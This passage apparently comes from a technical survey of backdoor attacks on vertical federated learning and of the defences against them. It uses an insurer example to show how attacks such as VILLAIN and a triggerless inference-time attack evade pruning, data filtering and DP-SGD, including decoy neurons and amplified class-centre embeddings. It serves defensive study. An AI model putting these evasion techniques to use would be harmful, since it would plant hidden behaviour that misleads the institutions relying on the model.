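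The insurer has $B$, its top model, but not $A$ or the raw data. It would therefore have to drop the part of the search that uses raw pictures, which is also the part that solves the problem of scale. Even full access might not help, because VILLAIN adds its trigger after the bottom model has run, and there may be no change to the raw data that would produce it. FeatureRE's default settings also limit the mask to 5 per cent of the features, or three numbers in an embedding of 64, whereas VILLAIN's trigger worked reliably when it covered 16 or more.

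Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CEPA*, avoid the problem of scale in a different way. They search for a separate small change $\delta_x$ to each picture $x$, such that all the changes cause nearly the same shift $\mu$ in an internal layer $f$:

$$\min_{\delta,\,\mu} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_x \Big( -\log p_t(x + \delta_x) + \lambda \lVert f(x + \delta_x) - f(x) - \mu \rVert^2 \Big).$$

Here $p_t$ is the predicted probability of the candidate class and $n$ is the number of pictures. The defender then divides the spread of the shifts, $\sigma$, by the length of their average, $\lVert \mu \rVert$. A backdoor should produce large, consistent shifts, and so an unusually low ratio. If a client multiplies all its features by ten, $\sigma$ and $\lVert \mu \rVert$ both grow tenfold and the ratio stays the same.

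CEPA still needs the raw pictures and the whole model. Without them, the insurer could only add shifts directly to the embeddings. It could then add the same shift to every customer's embedding, which makes $\sigma$ zero. The ratio would be zero for any class that some common shift can reach, whether or not the model has a backdoor. Li, Wang and colleagues also describe an earlier method that looks for the smallest common shift in an internal layer. The insurer could run this method with only the top model and stored embeddings, but it would again have to decide what counts as small.

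By contrast, the 2023 paper *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* examines the part of the model that produces embeddings. Its method searches for a trigger that gives different pictures nearly identical embeddings. This requires access to the encoder, which corresponds to the client's bottom model. Even if the wearables firm handed over its bottom model, the search could find nothing, because a client that uses VILLAIN can leave that model free of any trigger.

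More recent work tries to keep the search from mistaking ordinary features for triggers. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) suppresses, during the search, the features that normally identify a class. It also warns that a backdoor implanted with a low poisoning rate can work and still give a signal too weak for an outlier test to detect. *CSO-LLM* (2026) extends the approach to language models, where the search has to exclude words typical of a class because they can look like triggers.

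The insurer could adapt this idea by using its labels and stored embeddings to estimate which differences normally separate approved customers from rejected ones, then searching only for shifts in other directions. This would avoid the false alarm in the two-number example but also miss the trigger. Once the search excludes the direction $(2, -1)$, the only direction left is $(1, 2)$, which has no effect on the score. The trigger $(1, -1)$ changes the score only through its overlap with the excluded direction. Real embeddings have many more directions, so a search might still find a trigger like VILLAIN's fixed pattern. Triggers tailored to the target class, like those in the LMP and PMP attacks, would probably be harder to separate from honest data.

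## Pruning the neurons that carry a backdoor

The insurer can also try to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. Each neuron in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result on. If only some neurons respond to the trigger, pruning (deleting) them should disable the backdoor and leave the rest of the model working. The two pruning methods usually tested in papers on embeddings, Fine-Pruning and Adversarial Neuron Pruning, both come from work on image and speech models. Against VILLAIN they sometimes lower the attack success rate, but seldom by enough to protect the insurer.

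### Fine-Pruning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, consider a user who pays an outside company to train a model and gets back a complete network that may contain a backdoor. The user also has clean data that the company never saw. The neurons in these networks typically output

$$h = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b),$$

where $x$ is the neuron's input, $w$ its weights and $b$ its bias. A neuron is dormant when its output is zero. In models with a backdoor, some neurons stay dormant on ordinary inputs and become active when the trigger is present. The defence targets these neurons:

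1. Run the model on clean data and record each neuron's average output.
2. Delete neurons one by one, starting with the least active, and measure clean accuracy after each deletion.
3. Stop when accuracy falls below a chosen limit.
4. Retrain the remaining network briefly on clean data.

Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, which is the final layer that extracts features from the input. The first deletions changed nothing, because those neurons responded neither to clean inputs nor to the trigger. Later deletions sharply reduced the attack success rate, and clean accuracy fell only after that. The backdoors stopped working once 68 to 82 per cent of the layer's neurons were gone.

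An attacker who expects pruning can get around the first three steps. The attacker trains a clean model, deletes the neurons that are rarely active, trains the backdoor into the remaining neurons, and then puts the deleted ones back as decoys. The defender's pruning removes the decoys first. In a face recognition model, the attack kept working until pruning had cut clean accuracy to below 23 per cent. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a 2025 survey, also warns that attackers who plan for pruning can get around it.

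Retraining counters the decoys because clean inputs now activate the neurons that carry the backdoor, so training changes their weights. Retraining alone, without pruning, is less reliable against an ordinary backdoor, because a dormant neuron has a gradient of zero and training on clean data doesn't change it. The table gives attack success rates.

| Task and trigger | No defence | Retraining only | Fine-Pruning | Fine-Pruning against decoys |
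|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition, a pair of sunglasses | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech recognition, a noise pattern | 77% | 44% | 2% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, a sticky note | 99% | 92% | 29% | 37% |

Fine-Pruning never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. The traffic sign figures are higher partly because any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker.

Liu and colleagues also point out that a backdoor does not have to use dormant neurons. It could instead suppress neurons that clean inputs activate, or depend on how strongly a neuron responds. VILLAIN seems closer to this kind of backdoor, since its trigger raises and lowers numbers that honest embeddings also use.

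### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, look for neurons that are sensitive to changes in their weights and biases, rather than neurons that are inactive on clean data. They multiply the weights of each neuron $k$ by $1 + \delta_k$ and its bias by $1 + \xi_k$, where $\delta_k$ and $\xi_k$ lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ and are chosen to maximise the model's error on clean data. Under the same limit $\varepsilon$, models with a backdoor made more mistakes than clean models, and they misclassified most of these inputs as the target class, although no input carried the trigger. Wu and Wang attribute this to backdoor neurons that stay dormant on clean data but become active when their weights or biases are slightly larger.

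The method gives each of the $n$ neurons a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1, which scales its weights, and solves

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \Big[ \alpha\, L(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta,\, \xi \in [-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]^n} L\big((m + \delta) \odot w,\, (1 + \xi) \odot b\big) \Big].$$

$L$ is the average loss on clean data, and $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's weights or bias by that neuron's factor. The inner maximisation finds the most damaging changes, and the outer minimisation adjusts the masks to limit the harm they do. The term weighted by $\alpha$ keeps the model accurate without these changes. The defender then deletes every neuron whose mask is below a threshold. Wu and Wang used $\varepsilon = 0.4$, $\alpha = 0.2$ and a threshold of 0.2.

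Before the defence, six attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 93 to 100 per cent of the time. With 500 clean pictures and no retraining, the pruning method cut the success rate of five attacks to below 1 per cent and the sixth to 4 per cent. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points. Fine-Pruning, with the same 500 pictures, left one attack with a 65 per cent success rate. Two of the six attacks used clean-label poisoning, and both defences reduced their success rates to 4 per cent or less. VILLAIN's use of correctly labelled samples therefore does not by itself explain why it survives pruning.

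### When the server can prune only the top model

Both methods assume that the defender owns the whole network. The insurer owns only the top model, but VILLAIN adds its trigger after the bottom model has run, so the learned link is in the top model. If the client puts the trigger in its raw data instead, its bottom model may contain part of the link, and the insurer cannot prune that model.

The kind of network may matter more. Bai and colleagues, Cho and colleagues and *ProtoGuard-SL* all use top models with three fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. Wu and Wang found such layers harder to prune. In a small network for handwritten digits, deleting two neurons from a convolutional layer cut the attack success rate from 100 to 0.4 per cent and left clean accuracy at 99 per cent. Deleting 150 of the 512 neurons in the fully connected layer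 instead left the attack success rate at 4 per cent and reduced clean accuracy to 92 per cent.

They suspect that neurons in early layers are mainly responsible for recognising a simple trigger. The top model's first layer is the first to receive an embedding trigger, so the comparison is not exact. But they also pruned a network made only of fully connected layers. The attack success rate fell to 2 per cent, and clean accuracy fell by 4 points.

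A larger problem is that the trigger overlaps with the legitimate signal in the embedding. VILLAIN places its trigger on the embedding values that vary most between customers, partly because a shift there is harder to notice. The top model probably also uses those values to tell customers apart, so the neurons that respond to them are likely to be active on clean data too.

The insurer's simple weighted sum has no hidden neurons, so the closest equivalent to pruning is to delete one number from the wearables firm's embedding by setting its weight to zero. A sensitivity test like Wu and Wang's would point to the first number. Changing its weight of 2 by 40 per cent moves the rejected applicant's score by 0.8, while the same percentage change to the second weight moves it by only 0.2. With the first weight at zero, the applicant's honest score is

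$$m = 0 \times (-1) + (-1) \times 0.5 + 0 = -0.5,$$

compared with $-2.5$ before. With the trigger, it is

$$m' = 0 \times 0 + (-1) \times (-0.5) + 0 = 0.5,$$

and the insurer still approves the application.

Pruning has cut the trigger's effect from 3 points to 1, but it has cut the effect of the firm's honest embeddings by more. Before pruning, the firm's embedding of an approved customer, $(1, -0.5)$, contributed 5 points more than its embedding of the rejected applicant. It now contributes only 1 point more, the same as the trigger's effect. If the clinic contributes $-1$ for that approved customer, their score drops from 1.5 to $-0.5$ and the insurer wrongly turns them down.

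Deleting the second number works slightly better. The applicant's score becomes $-2$ without the trigger and 0 with it, just short of approval. But the trigger still adds 2 points, so a slightly larger one would succeed. The accuracy term in Wu and Wang's objective might stop the insurer from deleting either number, in which case the trigger keeps its full effect.

Both defences also need clean data, but the insurer cannot tell which stored embeddings a client has altered. If only 1 per cent carry the trigger, they will hardly change a neuron's average output, so Fine-Pruning's ranking should still be usable. Retraining on them is riskier, because the top model relearns the trigger from every poisoned sample. If a client starts tampering only after the model is in use, there is no implanted link to prune.

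### Results against VILLAIN

Bai and colleagues deleted up to 90 per cent of the neurons. VILLAIN's success rate stayed high at moderate levels of pruning and fell only when clean accuracy also fell. Adversarial Neuron Pruning reduced clean accuracy on MNIST, CINIC-10 and Give Me Some Credit but hardly reduced the attack's success rate. On the other three datasets, clean accuracy and the attack's success rate fell together.

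The table gives attack success rates from two later papers, with clean accuracy in brackets. "Ordinary pruning" refers to the method both papers call "model pruning", for which they cite *Fine-Pruning*.

| Test | No defence | Ordinary pruning | Adversarial Neuron Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues, CIFAR-10, attacker knows the labels | 99.84% (75.5%) | 99.76% (74.9%) | 99.80% (74.1%) |
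| Cho and colleagues, CIFAR-10, attacker infers the labels | 86.96% (76.8%) | 79.17% (75.3%) | 64.83% (73.4%) |
| Cho and colleagues, Bank Marketing, attacker infers the labels | 45.98% (94.4%) | 31.24% (91.4%) | 45.03% (94.3%) |
| *ProtoGuard-SL*, CIFAR-10 | 92% (80%) | 67% (74%) | 66% (77%) |
| *ProtoGuard-SL*, SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 95% (83%) | 88% (82%) | 75% (80%) |
| *ProtoGuard-SL*, Bank Marketing | 95% (84%) | 52% (75%) | 67% (77%) |

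The largest reduction in attack success is on Bank Marketing in *ProtoGuard-SL*, from 95 to 52 per cent. Some of the remaining successes may be ordinary errors, because on a two-class task every misclassified customer from outside the target class counts as a success for the attacker. A wearables firm could still sell approvals that worked about half the time, and the insurer would lose 9 percentage points of accuracy on clean data.

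When the attacker knew the labels, ordinary pruning lowered VILLAIN's success rate by less than one percentage point on each of Cho and colleagues' five datasets. It lowered the success rate of Xuan and colleagues' BadVFL, which puts its trigger in the raw data, by between 5 and 19 points, but never to below 73 per cent. Pruning may have reduced BadVFL's success more because its trigger isn't designed to use the parts of the embedding that vary most, so the top model may rely more on neurons that are otherwise less active to recognise it.

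### Why the results differ

Zhao and colleagues found that results for attacks and defences in vertical federated learning depend heavily on the test setup. The pruning figures are a good example.

The attacker's knowledge of the labels makes a large difference in Cho and colleagues' results. Wrong guesses about the labels weaken the learned link, and pruning may then be enough to break it. On CIFAR-10, about 11 per cent of the guesses were wrong. But the attackers who knew the labels also had a larger poisoning budget (50 per cent instead of 10) and started earlier (after 5 passes through the data instead of 20). The budget probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because pruning also failed in most cases against attackers who knew the labels when Cho and colleagues varied the budget between 10 and 90 per cent.

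The strength of the trigger also varied. Bai and colleagues used a default magnitude of 0.4, *ProtoGuard-SL* used 1, and Cho and colleagues used 3 on most datasets. Bai and Cho measured it in standard deviations. If *ProtoGuard-SL* did too, Cho's trigger was three times as strong as the one in *ProtoGuard-SL*. In the insurer's model, a trigger three times as large would still add 3 points after the first number was deleted, as much as the original trigger added before the deletion.

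The amount of pruning may explain some of the better results in *ProtoGuard-SL*. Against VILLAIN, ordinary pruning weakened the attack more on datasets where it also reduced clean accuracy more. Clean accuracy fell by 1 point on SVHN, 6 on CIFAR-10 and 9 on Bank Marketing, while the attack success rate fell by 7, 25 and 43 points respectively. The pattern is less clear for the other two attacks in the paper.

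Cho and colleagues tried pruning between 10 and 90 per cent and reported the setting with the lowest attack success rate that still preserved accuracy. A real insurer could not do this, because measuring the success rate requires the trigger. Their figures for ordinary pruning are therefore optimistic. Their figures for Adversarial Neuron Pruning may be too pessimistic, because both Cho and Bai varied its "ANP ratio" only up to 2 per cent. If that ratio is the share of neurons deleted, it is low, since Wu and Wang had to delete about 5 per cent of the neurons in a large image model and 28 per cent in their fully connected network.

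**The size of the top model** is harder to assess. The top model has three layers in all three papers, so depth does not explain the differences. A wider model might have more spare neurons that respond only to the trigger, which would make pruning easier. The bottom model seems to matter little. When *ProtoGuard-SL* tested two larger image networks as the bottom model, VILLAIN still succeeded 59 to 64 per cent of the time after pruning.

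## Cleaning the training data and dampening poisoned samples

Pruning is meant to repair a top model that has already learned the trigger. The insurer could act earlier by removing poisoned samples from the training data or limiting how much any one sample can change the model. Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for samples that stand apart from the rest of their class, and Anti-Backdoor Learning looks for samples the model learns unusually fast. Other defences add noise to the gradients or shorten them, mainly to stop clients from working out the labels.

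### Looking for samples that stand apart

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the idea that a model can give two pictures the same label for different reasons. Suppose that an attacker puts a sticky note on pictures of stop signs and labels them "speed limit". The model recognises a real speed limit sign by its ordinary features, but it recognises the poisoned picture by the features of a stop sign plus the note. The difference should show up in the activations, which are the outputs of the model's neurons. The defender takes these steps:

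1. Train the model on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training sample through the model and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Group the samples by label and compress each sample's activations to about ten numbers.
4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each sample to the nearer of two centres.
5. Decide whether one of the clusters is poisoned.

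The last step is necessary because k-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class. Chen and colleagues got the best results by training a new model without the suspect cluster and using it to classify the samples they had left out. The new model was not trained to link the sticky note to speed limits, so it classifies the poisoned pictures as stop signs. Let $l$ be the number of left-out samples that the new model assigns to their training label, and $p$ the number it assigns to the most common other label. If $l/p$ is below 1, the defender treats the cluster as poisoned.

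On handwritten digits with 10 per cent of the data poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean samples with nearly 100 per cent accuracy. Clustering the raw images instead was 59 per cent accurate. The method needs no data known to be clean.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replace the clusters with a score for each sample. Let $R(x_i)$ be the activations for sample $i$ and $\bar{R}$ their average over all samples with the same label. The defender finds the direction $v$ in which the activations of that class vary most, and computes

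$$\tau_i = \big( (R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v \big)^2 .$$

If the poisoned samples form a distant group, they account for much of the variation, so $v$ points towards them and their scores are high. The defender deletes the highest-scoring samples, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have poisoned, and retrains the model from scratch.

On CIFAR-10, this usually removed all or nearly all of the poisoned pictures, and the attack success rate fell to about the level of a clean model. In one test, 57 of 250 poisoned pictures remained, but the success rate fell from 74 to 2 per cent. A filter can therefore miss some poisoned samples, as long as too few remain for the model to learn the trigger again. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models that process computer code.

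Both methods work less well when poisoned samples resemble clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on an attack that does not rely on wrong labels. Although the defence was given the poisoned class and could flag 135 pictures to find 100 poisoned ones, it found none for most pairs of classes. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) adds that subtle triggers, such as a single changed pixel on CIFAR-10, can make poisoned and clean activations hard to separate. Tran and colleagues did detect single-pixel triggers, but their poisoned pictures were mislabelled, which probably made them easier to find.

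### Applying these methods to embeddings

The insurer can carry out some of these steps but not others.

| Step | Can the insurer do it? |
|---|---|
| Look at the suspicious raw samples | No, the records stay with the clients |
| Correct the wrong labels | There are none to correct |
| Cluster or score activations | Yes, in the top model |
| Cluster or score the embeddings it receives | Yes, separately for each client |
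| Delete samples and retrain | Partly: it can retrain the top model on stored embeddings, but retraining the whole system requires new embeddings from every client |

Given the first row, the insurer cannot use a helpful check that Chen and colleagues suggest, in which a person looks at the average picture of each cluster. In their example, this would show stop signs among the speed limit signs. The insurer has only vectors to look at, and with an embedding trigger the underlying records are genuine anyway.

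Correct labels also defeat Chen and colleagues' test for a poisoned cluster. Suppose the insurer does find a cluster made up entirely of VILLAIN's poisoned samples. It trains a new top model without those samples, then uses that model to classify them. They really are approved customers, so the new model will probably label most of them "approve". The ratio $l/p$ is then well above 1, and the insurer concludes that the cluster is clean.

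The insurer could instead rely on cluster size. Chen and colleagues found that clean classes split fairly evenly, 70 to 30 at most, so a much smaller cluster would look suspicious. This works only if k-means separates embeddings with the trigger from clean ones, rather than, for example, young customers from old ones.

Tran and colleagues' mathematics gives an idea of when a trigger would stand out. If a share $\varepsilon$ of a class carries a trigger $t$, the trigger adds

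$$\varepsilon (1 - \varepsilon) \lVert t \rVert^2$$

to the variance in its own direction. Suppose that the wearables firm's embeddings have 64 numbers, each with a variance of 1 within the class. VILLAIN's default trigger shifts each number by 0.4, so $\lVert t \rVert^2 = 64 \times 0.4^2 = 10.24$. With 10 per cent of the class poisoned, as in the CIFAR-10 tests, the trigger adds 0.92.

If the 64 numbers were uncorrelated, the variance would be 1 in every direction except the trigger's, where it would be 1.92, so the method would find it. But numbers in an embedding are usually correlated. If the same total variance were concentrated in ten directions, each would have a variance of 6.4, and $v$ would mostly reflect ordinary differences between customers.

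The outcome therefore depends on how the attacker sets up the trigger. Cho and colleagues mostly used a trigger of 3 standard deviations, which in this example would add about 52 to the variance and be easy to detect. An insurance case could favour the attacker. If the insurer approves 80 per cent of customers and the firm poisons 1 per cent of all embeddings, only 1.25 per cent of the approved class carries the trigger, and the default trigger would add just 0.13 to the variance.

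Bai and colleagues, Cho and colleagues and *ProtoGuard-SL* did not test activation clustering or spectral signatures, so there are no results for VILLAIN to check this against. The closest evidence is a plot in *ProtoGuard-SL* where poisoned and honest embeddings largely overlap under VILLAIN. A two-dimensional plot can hide a separation in 64 dimensions, but the overlap is why that paper's own filter transforms the embeddings before looking for outliers.

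Deleting poisoned samples is also a less lasting fix for embeddings than for photographs. A poisoned photograph stays the same throughout training, so the defender has to remove it only once. But a client sends a new embedding for each customer in every pass through the data, and Bai and colleagues assume the client chooses which passes and which customers to poison. If the insurer discards one embedding, the client can poison a different customer's in the next pass. If the insurer instead removes the customer from training altogether, it loses a genuine record.

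The insurer could also use the repeated submissions to detect poisoning. Bai and colleagues suggest comparing a client's embeddings with those it sent earlier. Clean embeddings change gradually as the bottom model learns, while a newly added trigger would cause a sudden jump. According to Cho and colleagues, VILLAIN lowers the client's learning rate once poisoning begins, which should make the gradual changes smaller and the jump easier to see. An attacker who expected this check could strengthen the trigger gradually.

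None of this helps against the inference-only attack by Liu and colleagues, because the training data contains no poisoned embeddings.

### Samples that the model learns too quickly

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) aims to train a clean model on poisoned data, even when the defender does not know whether there is any poison. It relies on the fact that a model often learns a simple trigger faster than the ordinary features of a class. The defender first trains the model for a while and isolates a small set of samples, $D_b$, whose loss has fallen unusually fast. The defender then continues training on the remaining samples, $D_c$, while making the model unlearn the isolated ones:

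$$\min_\theta \; L(D_c; \theta) - L(D_b; \theta),$$

where $L$ is the average loss and $\theta$ are the model's parameters. The minus sign means that training increases the loss on the isolated samples, which should break the link between the trigger and the target class.

The insurer can try this without seeing any raw data, because it calculates the loss for every customer. Bai and colleagues tested it against VILLAIN. The table shows their results for a trigger that covers the whole embedding.

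| Dataset | Detection accuracy | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5% | 100% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 99.7% | 76.7% |
| CINIC-10 | 4.2% | 99.9% | 63.2% |
| ImageNette | 2.0% | 92.3% | 70.3% |
| Bank Marketing | 5.4% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 7.2% | 100% | 78.7% |

If detection accuracy means the share of isolated samples that were actually poisoned, choosing samples at random would score about 1 per cent, the poisoning rate in most of Bai and colleagues' experiments. The defence did little better. With a shorter trigger on ImageNette, detection accuracy was only 0.2 per cent and the attack success rate was 64 per cent, the lowest in the test. The weaker trigger is a more likely reason for that lower success rate than the defence, which found almost no poisoned samples.

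Bai and colleagues explain the result by saying that the defence expects poisoned samples to have a lower loss, whereas VILLAIN makes them "more learnable". This is puzzling, because a sample that is easier to learn should have a lower loss and be easier to detect. The correct labels offer a better explanation, which the insurer's simple model can illustrate. For a customer with the label "approve" and a score of $m$, the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$:

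| Sample labelled "approve" | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled applicant, before the model learns the trigger | −2.5 | 2.58 |
| Real approved customer, before the model learns the trigger | 2.5 | 0.079 |
| The same customer with the trigger, after the model learns it | 5.5 | 0.004 |
| Very good customer without a trigger | 6 | 0.002 |

In an ordinary backdoor attack, the model's loss on a mislabelled applicant starts high and drops sharply once the model learns the trigger. VILLAIN poisons the records of real approved customers, for whom the loss is already low and has little room to fall. Even after the model learns the trigger, the loss is lower for some honest customers than for the poisoned ones. If the insurer isolated the samples with the lowest loss, it would mostly pick its best customers and then train the model to misjudge them.

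Timing may matter too. VILLAIN needs a reasonably well-trained model before it can infer labels, so it starts poisoning late, after 20 passes through the data in Cho and colleagues' tests. A defence that picks out the samples the model learns quickly would find no triggers if it ran before poisoning started.

### Noise and compression in the gradients

The server can also alter the gradients that it returns to clients. One way is DP-SGD, a training method based on differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about a single record. It shortens each gradient $g$ to a maximum length $C$, a step called clipping, and adds random noise $z$:

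$$\tilde{g} = g \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g \rVert}\right) + z .$$

A smaller "privacy budget" means more noise. Gradient compression instead keeps only the largest numbers in each gradient and sets the rest to zero.

Both make labels harder to infer but leave some of the information intact. In the earlier example, the wearables firm received $(0.16, -0.08)$ if the applicant's label was "reject" and $(-1.84, 0.92)$ if it was "approve". Compression that keeps one of the two numbers gives $(0.16, 0)$ and $(-1.84, 0)$, which still differ in sign. Clipping to a length of 0.2 leaves the first gradient unchanged and shortens the second to about $(-0.18, 0.09)$. The gradients are now almost equally long, which would defeat VILLAIN's comparison of lengths. However, they still point in opposite directions, and only the noise can hide that difference.

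Bai and colleagues measured how well VILLAIN could still infer labels on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Setting | Label inference accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | Privacy budget of 5 | 91% | 64% |
| DP-SGD | Privacy budget of 1 | 68% | 54% |
| Compression | Keeps 50% of the numbers | 87% | 66% |
| Compression | Keeps 15% of the numbers | 17% | 15% |
| Noise, then compression | Keeps 50% of the numbers | 65% | 54% |
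| Noise, then compression | Keeps 30% of the numbers | 15% | 18% |

Without these defences, clean accuracy was about 77 per cent. Each defence stopped label inference only at settings that also made the model useless, because the bottom models learn from the same gradients that reveal the labels.

Two later papers measured the effect of differential privacy on the whole attack. The table shows their results for VILLAIN.

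| Test | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues, CIFAR-10, attacker infers the labels | 86.96% → 20.40% | 76.8% → 75.0% |
| Cho and colleagues, CIFAR-10, attacker knows the labels | 99.84% → 64.13% | 75.5% → 75.5% |
| Cho and colleagues, Bank Marketing, attacker infers the labels | 45.98% → 52.60% | 94.4% → 92.8% |
| Cho and colleagues, Bank Marketing, attacker knows the labels | 99.98% → 55.93% | 93.7% → 92.5% |
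| *ProtoGuard-SL*, CIFAR-10 | 92% → 77% | 80% → 74% |
| *ProtoGuard-SL*, SVHN | 95% → 91% | 83% → 80% |
| *ProtoGuard-SL*, Bank Marketing | 95% → 89% | 84% → 82% |

The drop from 87 to 20 per cent is much larger than anything pruning achieved in Cho and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, and clean accuracy fell by less than two points. The noise did little to hide the labels. Cho and colleagues report that label inference on CIFAR-10 was 88 per cent accurate with DP-SGD and 89 per cent without it, so the attacker could still find the right customers to poison. The defence was nevertheless much weaker against an attacker who already knew the labels.

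A more likely explanation is that DP-SGD weakened each poisoned sample's effect on the top model. In its usual form, DP-SGD also clips and adds noise to the gradients that update the model's own weights. VILLAIN strengthens its trigger through many small updates in the same direction, and clipping limits the size of each one. With enough poisoned samples, the limited updates can still add up. This fits Cho and colleagues' finding that DP-SGD helped to some extent when the attacker poisoned few samples, but the attack success rate rose significantly as the number grew. The attackers who knew the labels could also poison more samples, up to 50 per cent of the target class, and started earlier, so knowing the labels is only one possible reason for their success.

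The amount of poison may also explain the weaker results in *ProtoGuard-SL*, where the attacker poisoned 5 per cent of the data. If that means 5 per cent of all samples, it is about half the target class on CIFAR-10.

Several attackers working together can also overcome DP-SGD. When three of eight clients cooperated and knew the labels, VILLAIN still succeeded 80 to 98 per cent of the time. DP-SGD sometimes made attacks with a trigger in the raw data more successful. On ImageNette, it raised the success rate of Xuan and colleagues' BadVFL from 61 to 78 per cent when the attacker had to infer the labels.

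### Inferring labels without the gradients

If attackers can work out the labels from their own data, hiding them in the gradients does not help. Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning*, describe an attack in which several dishonest clients do this together. They know the labels of a small number of samples, for example fewer than 1 per cent, and proceed as follows:

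1. The attackers share their raw features with one another, so that each has a fuller picture of every sample.
2. Each attacker trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a sample into a short code and can generate new samples from such codes. The training brings codes with the same label closer together and pushes others apart.
3. Each attacker uses the codes to guess which samples belong to the target class, and the group takes a majority vote.
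4. The attackers replace their features of the chosen samples with generated ones that resemble the target class, and add parts of a shared trigger.

For the second step, the attackers take a known sample $a$, another sample $b$ with the same label and a sample $c$ with a different label. They minimise

$$\max\big(0,\; d(a, b) - d(a, c) + \kappa\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two codes. The loss reaches zero once $c$ is farther from $a$ than $b$ is, by at least the margin $\kappa$.

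The generated features in the last step serve the same purpose as Turner and colleagues' distorted photographs. In one set of CIFAR-10 tests, the attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time with generated features and 12 per cent without them. The attackers vote because the trigger is complete only if they poison the same samples. When each attacker followed its own guesses instead, the success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 99 to 34 per cent.

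Lee and colleagues then added noise to the gradients. VILLAIN and BadVFL became much less effective, while the cooperative attack remained almost as effective as before. Lee and colleagues conclude that a server can stop the two older attacks this way without much harm to clean accuracy. This holds for their simpler datasets, but on CIFAR-10 the noise reduced clean accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

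The attack requires the attackers to share their raw data with each other. In the insurance example, the wearables firm and the clinic are not legally allowed to do this. The attackers also put the trigger in that data, where an auditor could find it. Their features must be informative enough to reveal the labels, and step counts may not be.

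## An attack that leaves training untouched

Pruning and data cleaning are meant to find traces that an attacker left during training. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (Liu et al.) describes an inference-only attack that leaves no such traces. The client trains honestly, keeps a copy of the embeddings it sends, and at inference replaces a person's true embedding with a vector typical of the target class.

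By the end of training, the top model already distinguishes approved customers from rejected ones, so the wearables firm only has to make a rejected applicant look like an approved customer and doesn't need to implant a trigger.

### How the client builds the vector

The client needs a few labelled examples. In the main tests it had one per class. It takes these steps:

1. In the last pass through the training data, it stores the embedding it sends for each customer.
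2. It runs its labelled examples through its bottom model and uses the results to sort the stored embeddings into classes with a clustering algorithm.
3. It calculates the centre $c_t$ of the embeddings that it has assigned to the target class $t$.
4. For each person whose result it wants to change, it sends

$$\tilde{e} = \eta\, c_t + \delta,$$

where $\eta$ is an amplification factor and $\delta$ is fresh random noise.

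Suppose the centre for approved customers in the insurer's simple model is $(1, -0.5)$. If the wearables firm sends this centre instead of the rejected applicant's embedding, without amplification or noise, the score rises from $-2.5$ to $2.5$ and the insurer approves the application.

With more clients, one typical vector may not be enough. If three other clients together contribute $-4$, the total is $-1.5$ and the insurer still turns the applicant down. An amplification factor of 3 raises the firm's contribution from 2.5 to 7.5 and the total to 3.5. Liu and colleagues recommend a factor slightly above the number of honest clients per attacker, which is slightly above 3 when one client in four is an attacker. Factors more than twice that number usually made the attack much less successful.

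Without the noise, the client would send the same vector for different people, which the server could easily notice. A moderate amount of noise also made the attack more successful.

### Results without a defence

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on four image datasets and the advertising dataset Criteo. They divided the features at random among four clients, or three for Criteo, and made one client the attacker. The table compares the attack's success rate with VILLAIN's in the same tests.

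| Dataset | Triggerless attack | VILLAIN | Clean accuracy, triggerless attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.97% | 1.89% | 96.48% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 86.06% | 11.57% | 86.48% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.08% | 7.85% | 65.15% |
| CINIC-10 | 88.54% | 0.00% | 56.53% |
| Criteo | 100.00% | 99.96% | 77.55% |

The Criteo result is weak evidence for either attack. Clean accuracy was about 77.5 per cent regardless of the attack or the number of parties. The model may have put almost every example in the larger class, in which case nearly any embedding would have counted as a successful attack.

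The comparison probably also understates how well VILLAIN works. On CIFAR-10, label inference was about 21 per cent accurate for every attack in the test, far below what Bai and colleagues reported for VILLAIN's own method. VILLAIN did much better in Cho and colleagues' tests, which also had four clients. In Liu and colleagues' tests with only two parties, its success rate on CIFAR-10 was 99 per cent.

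It may seem odd that the triggerless attack does so well when most of its guesses about the labels are wrong. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the way embeddings naturally cluster by class. Amplification probably helps too. Suppose that only 60 per cent of the customers the wearables firm takes for approved ones really are, and that the rest have embeddings of $(-1, 0.5)$. The centre is then

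$$0.6 \times (1, -0.5) + 0.4 \times (-1, 0.5) = (0.2, -0.1),$$

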